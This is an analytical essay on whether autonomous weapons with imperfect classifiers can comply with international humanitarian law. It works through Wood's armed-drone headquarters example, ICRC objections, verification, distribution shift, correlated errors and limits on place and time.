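1. Distinction governs attacks, not weapons. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and the person who fires it has to.
2. Every weapon has limits. Some anti-tank weapons recognise vehicles by sound or ground vibration and may hit a tractor. That is a reason to keep them away from farms, but they may still be lawful elsewhere.
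3. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decide.
4. Commanders who know what errors a system makes can therefore work out where they may lawfully use it.
5. Attackers must minimise incidental harm to civilians. If the system would harm fewer civilians than any other weapon that could do the job, using it may be obligatory as well as lawful.

The first step needs a qualification, as Wood accepts, because the law also bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this ban would probably cover systems that keep learning after launch, because their users could not foresee what they would strike.

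Lawyers call the third step the Rendulic Rule, after a defendant in the Hostages Case, a trial of German generals at Nuremberg. It protects commanders who make reasonable mistakes but does not excuse guesswork. Sari cites the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal's judgment on the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges found no credible intelligence that enemy forces were inside the walls, so the claim that some might have been there was no defence.

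Test results are also information that a commander should consider. A commander who launches a drone without asking how often its classifier mistakes tools for rifles is in a weak legal position if the army has measured that error rate or could feasibly have done so.

### The headquarters

Wood tests the argument on an imaginary enemy headquarters in a city. Most of the people inside are soldiers, but five to ten are civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen people work in the office building next door. Wood supposes that the headquarters is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths.

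The attacker has two weapons. One is a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building and pose a small risk to the neighbours. The other is the small armed drone mentioned earlier, which misclassifies mops as rifles. It recognises combat dress very reliably and weapons less reliably, so it would kill every soldier and three to five civilians holding objects it misclassifies as weapons. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and that bombing the building instead would be illegal unless the army needs to save the drone for another mission.

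If ten civilians are inside and the drone shoots four, its false-combatant rate is 40%, which would fail any plausible acceptance test. But the bomb would have killed all ten, so the error rate alone doesn't determine whether the attack is lawful.

But the bomb is only one alternative to the unsupervised drone. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If the drone can send video out of the building, a soldier could watch it and refuse to fire on the cleaner. The attacker might also wait until the civilians have gone home. Under Wood's fifth step, either option would be preferable to the unsupervised drone if feasible.

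The example also counts only civilians. Suppose 60 soldiers are inside, and ten of them drop their weapons and raise their hands when they hear the first shots. The bomb would have killed those ten while they were still lawful targets. The drone recognises their uniforms and shoots them after they have become protected. The drone has then shot 14 protected persons, the ten soldiers and four civilians, while the bomb kills ten protected persons, all civilians, although it kills more people in total.

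Wood partly anticipates this in a note. Article 40 of Additional Protocol I forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood infers that autonomous weapons need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless an army uses them only in ways that avoid the problem, such as single strikes. A drone that shoots its way through a building makes more than a single strike, and Wood's description of it does not include the ability to recognise such people.

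### Is the cleaner a target or a bystander?

The bomb might kill a cleaner who happens to be near its target, while the drone selects the cleaner as its target. The first death can be lawful as incidental harm, but the law forbids making a civilian the object of attack, whatever the military advantage.

The ICRC considers each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages someone to be a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. It calls an attack indiscriminate if, for example, a system is sent to destroy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it. By the same reasoning, sending the drone into a building where mops will foreseeably trigger it would be indiscriminate.

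Sari's analysis supports the same conclusion. The duty to verify a target concerns the specific person about to be attacked, so knowing that most people in the headquarters are soldiers does not satisfy that duty for the cleaner. Sari also argues that the proportionality rule applies only to attacks directed at a specific military objective, and the cleaner is not one. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, so an unavoidable mistake need not be a breach. But the attacker in Wood's example expects the mistakes before launching the drone.

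Wood replies by asking who broke the law, and when. The commander directed the drone at a headquarters, which is a military objective. Wood argues that the drone is not an agent and so can't "attack" anyone in the legal sense. It carries out a process, much as a guided missile follows its program. If launching a weapon that distinguishes badly is unlawful, using the bomb should be worse, because it does not distinguish at all. In both cases, the commander also intends to destroy the headquarters, knowing that civilians will die.

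Some scholars would accept the comparison and condemn both weapons, since the civilians are certain to die in the bombing. Wood says the International Criminal Court also takes this view. Wood rejects it because it would reward armies for surrounding themselves with hostages.

Wood's reply is persuasive for this building because the building is itself a lawful target. There is no headquarters on the village road. An army could not lawfully bomb the village to kill one man who might be carrying a rifle, so it cannot justify a drone strike on him by arguing that a bomb would do more damage. Only the man's own status could make it lawful to shoot him. If an army could call the whole village its objective, it could describe every mistaken shot there as incidental.

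### Judgements that go out of date

Wood quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 objection that fully autonomous weapons could not "sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians". The ICRC's version is that the difference often depends on context. Suppose two civilians steal rifles from an army base, one to sell them and the other to arm the enemy. Only the second is taking a direct part in hostilities, though both thefts look the same. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Belgium and France regard it as surrender while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk.

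Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that distinction requires judgements about context as well as recognition, so a recognition score measures only part of what a soldier has to do.

Wood answers that commanders supply the context when they choose where to send the weapon. In a war between uniformed armies, the weapon's remaining task is mostly to recognise equipment and clothing. Where fighters look like civilians, the weapon could be programmed to hold fire until someone commits a hostile act, as human soldiers often have to.

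This answer is less convincing when circumstances change after launch. In 2019 the ICRC said combatants must make these judgements "reasonably proximate in time to the attack", and that any assumptions must stay valid until the attack is carried out. A commander who launches a drone at 14:00 cannot know which soldiers will be unconscious at 14:10. The ICRC therefore wants users to be sure at launch that every possible strike would be lawful. Sari thinks users cannot finish verifying a target at launch, because nobody yet knows who or what the weapon will select. If Sari is right, the machine has to do part of the verification.

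How well a machine can distinguish lawful targets depends on which features it recognises. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy identifies hostile air-defence radars by their emissions, the feature that puts them in the target category. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb with image recognition, relies on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones. A classifier of people also relies on proxies, and a uniform is a poor proxy for being a lawful target when the wearer may be unconscious and therefore protected.

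### Killing a person on a sensor match

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the classifier made no mistakes. In 2021 the ICRC objected that they replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). These objections apply to correctly identified enemy soldiers as well as protected persons.

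The ICRC also gives legal reasons for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. A target profile is fixed in advance, but a person's status can change within seconds. Large numbers of weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury could leave no survivors, which Article 40 forbids.

The main precedent for the ICRC's proposed ban is the landmine, which the ICRC regards as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. States restricted mines in 1980, then in 1996 added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. Most states decided that this was still not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned those in 1997. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal. The ICRC's proposal would likewise treat weapons that target people differently from those that target objects.

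The analogy with landmines is imperfect. A mine responds to anyone who steps on it and can lie in the ground for decades, whereas a classifier is designed to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a small drone's battery soon runs out.

Wood opposes blanket bans because each use of a weapon has to be judged in its own setting. Wood writes about distinction and says little about dignity. The closest Wood comes to answering the moral objection is to argue that machines do not decide to kill anyone, since a human decides to launch them. The ICRC agrees that a human makes that decision, but objects that the human doesn't choose the particular person who will die.

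In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller answer the moral objection by arguing that, if machines came to obey the law better than soldiers do, a ban would mean accepting more deaths so that humans could do the killing. That is a serious drawback, and supporters of a ban should acknowledge it. But the argument does not refute the view that how someone is killed matters as well as how many die.

### Are the errors predictable?

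Wood's fourth step assumes that commanders know roughly what errors to expect. The headquarters example gives a figure of three to five deaths, but a real army would have to estimate that figure from tests.

Suppose tests in similar buildings showed that the classifier mistook 40% of civilians for combatants. With ten civilians inside, the drone would shoot four on average. Even if that rate is right and the errors are independent, it would shoot fewer than three or more than five in about one attack in three. A commander can allow for this variation.

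Distribution shift is harder to allow for, because the 40% figure may be wrong under the conditions of the attack. For example, the testers may have filmed in well-lit offices, while the attack cuts the power. Bo raises this objection to accuracy rates, and the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) called image recognition "brittle" for a similar reason. Project Maven's early scores in unfamiliar terrain support that description, though they did not measure errors on protected persons.

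Even if the drone shot all ten civilians in the headquarters, it would kill no more civilians than the bomb, provided it stayed in the building. The bomb therefore sets an upper limit on civilian deaths, and the comparison holds even if the drone's errors are unpredictable or the estimate of them is wrong. Where bombing would be unlawful, there is no such limit, so the commander needs a reliable estimate.

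A commander has no reliable estimate of a classifier's error rate outside the conditions in which it was tested. The ICRC says that activating a weapon without knowing what might trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, comparable to firing blind. Wood asks whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission" and expects less predictable systems to have fewer lawful uses. On either view, an army should not use a classifier to attack people in untested conditions. Distribution shift therefore greatly reduces the number of attacks that Wood's reading of the law would allow, though it does not refute that reading.

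A commander may also use the classifier outside the conditions it was tested in without realising it. If enemy soldiers began wearing civilian clothes last week, the drone's video may look much as it did during the tests. A commander who reasonably relied on those tests may have broken no rule, even if the drone kills a dozen civilians. Whether the commander is to blame depends on the information reasonably available, so clearing the commander does not show that the weapon is safe.

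Bo points out that developers, data labellers, testers and operators can all contribute to the errors of such systems, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible. In aviation, people tended to blame the pilot even after automated systems had taken over much of the flying.

### One error in every copy

If an army installs the same classifier in thousands of drones, the drones' mistakes will not be independent. Suppose an aid agency hands out a new long-handled water pump, and 100 human sentries each meet someone carrying one. If each sentry has an independent 5% chance of mistaking the pump for a weapon, they will make about five mistakes in total, and almost never more than 15.

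If the sentries are replaced by 100 drones running copies of one classifier, and there is a 5% chance that this classifier mistakes the pump for a weapon, the average is still five mistakes. But there is a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance of 100. A commander who knew only the average would have no warning that all 100 drones could make the mistake together.

In practice, both soldiers and drones share some of their errors but not all. Soldiers' mistakes are partly linked because they share briefings and expectations, while drones running the same classifier may make different mistakes because they see the same object from different angles. Shared errors also have an advantage, since engineers can correct the fault in every copy of the classifier, but only after they discover it.

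### Limits on place and time

Wood accepts that an autonomous weapon without limits on where and how long it operates could be very dangerous. The ICRC wants such limits for every autonomous weapon that it would not ban. If a commander has just observed a building and confines a drone to it for ten minutes, the light, the weather and the people inside should be close to what the commander saw. That makes it much easier to check whether the tests covered those conditions.

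Limits also reduce the number of people exposed to a classifier's errors. Suppose a change in conditions raises the share of civilians it mislabels as combatants from 1% to 10%. In a town of 5,000 civilians, the expected number mislabelled rises from 50 to 500, while in a building with ten civilians it rises from 0.1 to 1.

However, a boundary does not make the classifier better at recognising the people inside it. The water pump remains just as unfamiliar to the classifier if the flight lasts ten minutes instead of ten hours.

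The ICRC would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. That would remove most of the danger to civilians, but wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be at risk because they are usually where the fighting is. Confining a weapon to a trench, for example, does not protect a soldier lying unconscious in it. Limiting weapons to single strikes, as Wood suggests, would prevent a weapon from hitting people wounded by its own first shot, but not those wounded earlier.

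### What measurement could settle

Trabucco and Heller argue that whether machines can obey the law better than soldiers is an empirical question. For each legal principle, they would list the mental tasks it requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which each does better. One of their scenarios involves women cutting grass with sickles near the site of earlier attacks. CNA (2018) describes a very similar real case in which soldiers mistook girls with sickles for armed men.

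Testers could stage that scene for both soldiers and classifiers. To check whether time limits work, they could also test a classifier at the start of a flight and again after 10, 30 and 60 minutes, and see whether errors increase as the scene changes.

Bo doubts that such comparisons can settle much, because there are no good statistics on human errors and no agreement on how many errors are tolerable. Experiments could provide the missing statistics, but they could not produce agreement on how many errors to tolerate.

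An experiment also cannot show whether the shot at the cleaner is a separate attack or part of an attack on the headquarters. States could answer that in a treaty, or courts in a judgment, but when Bo wrote in 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. The moral objection to killing people on the basis of a sensor match does not depend on error rates, but someone who rejects that objection would still need to know the error rates before sending Wood's drone into a building.
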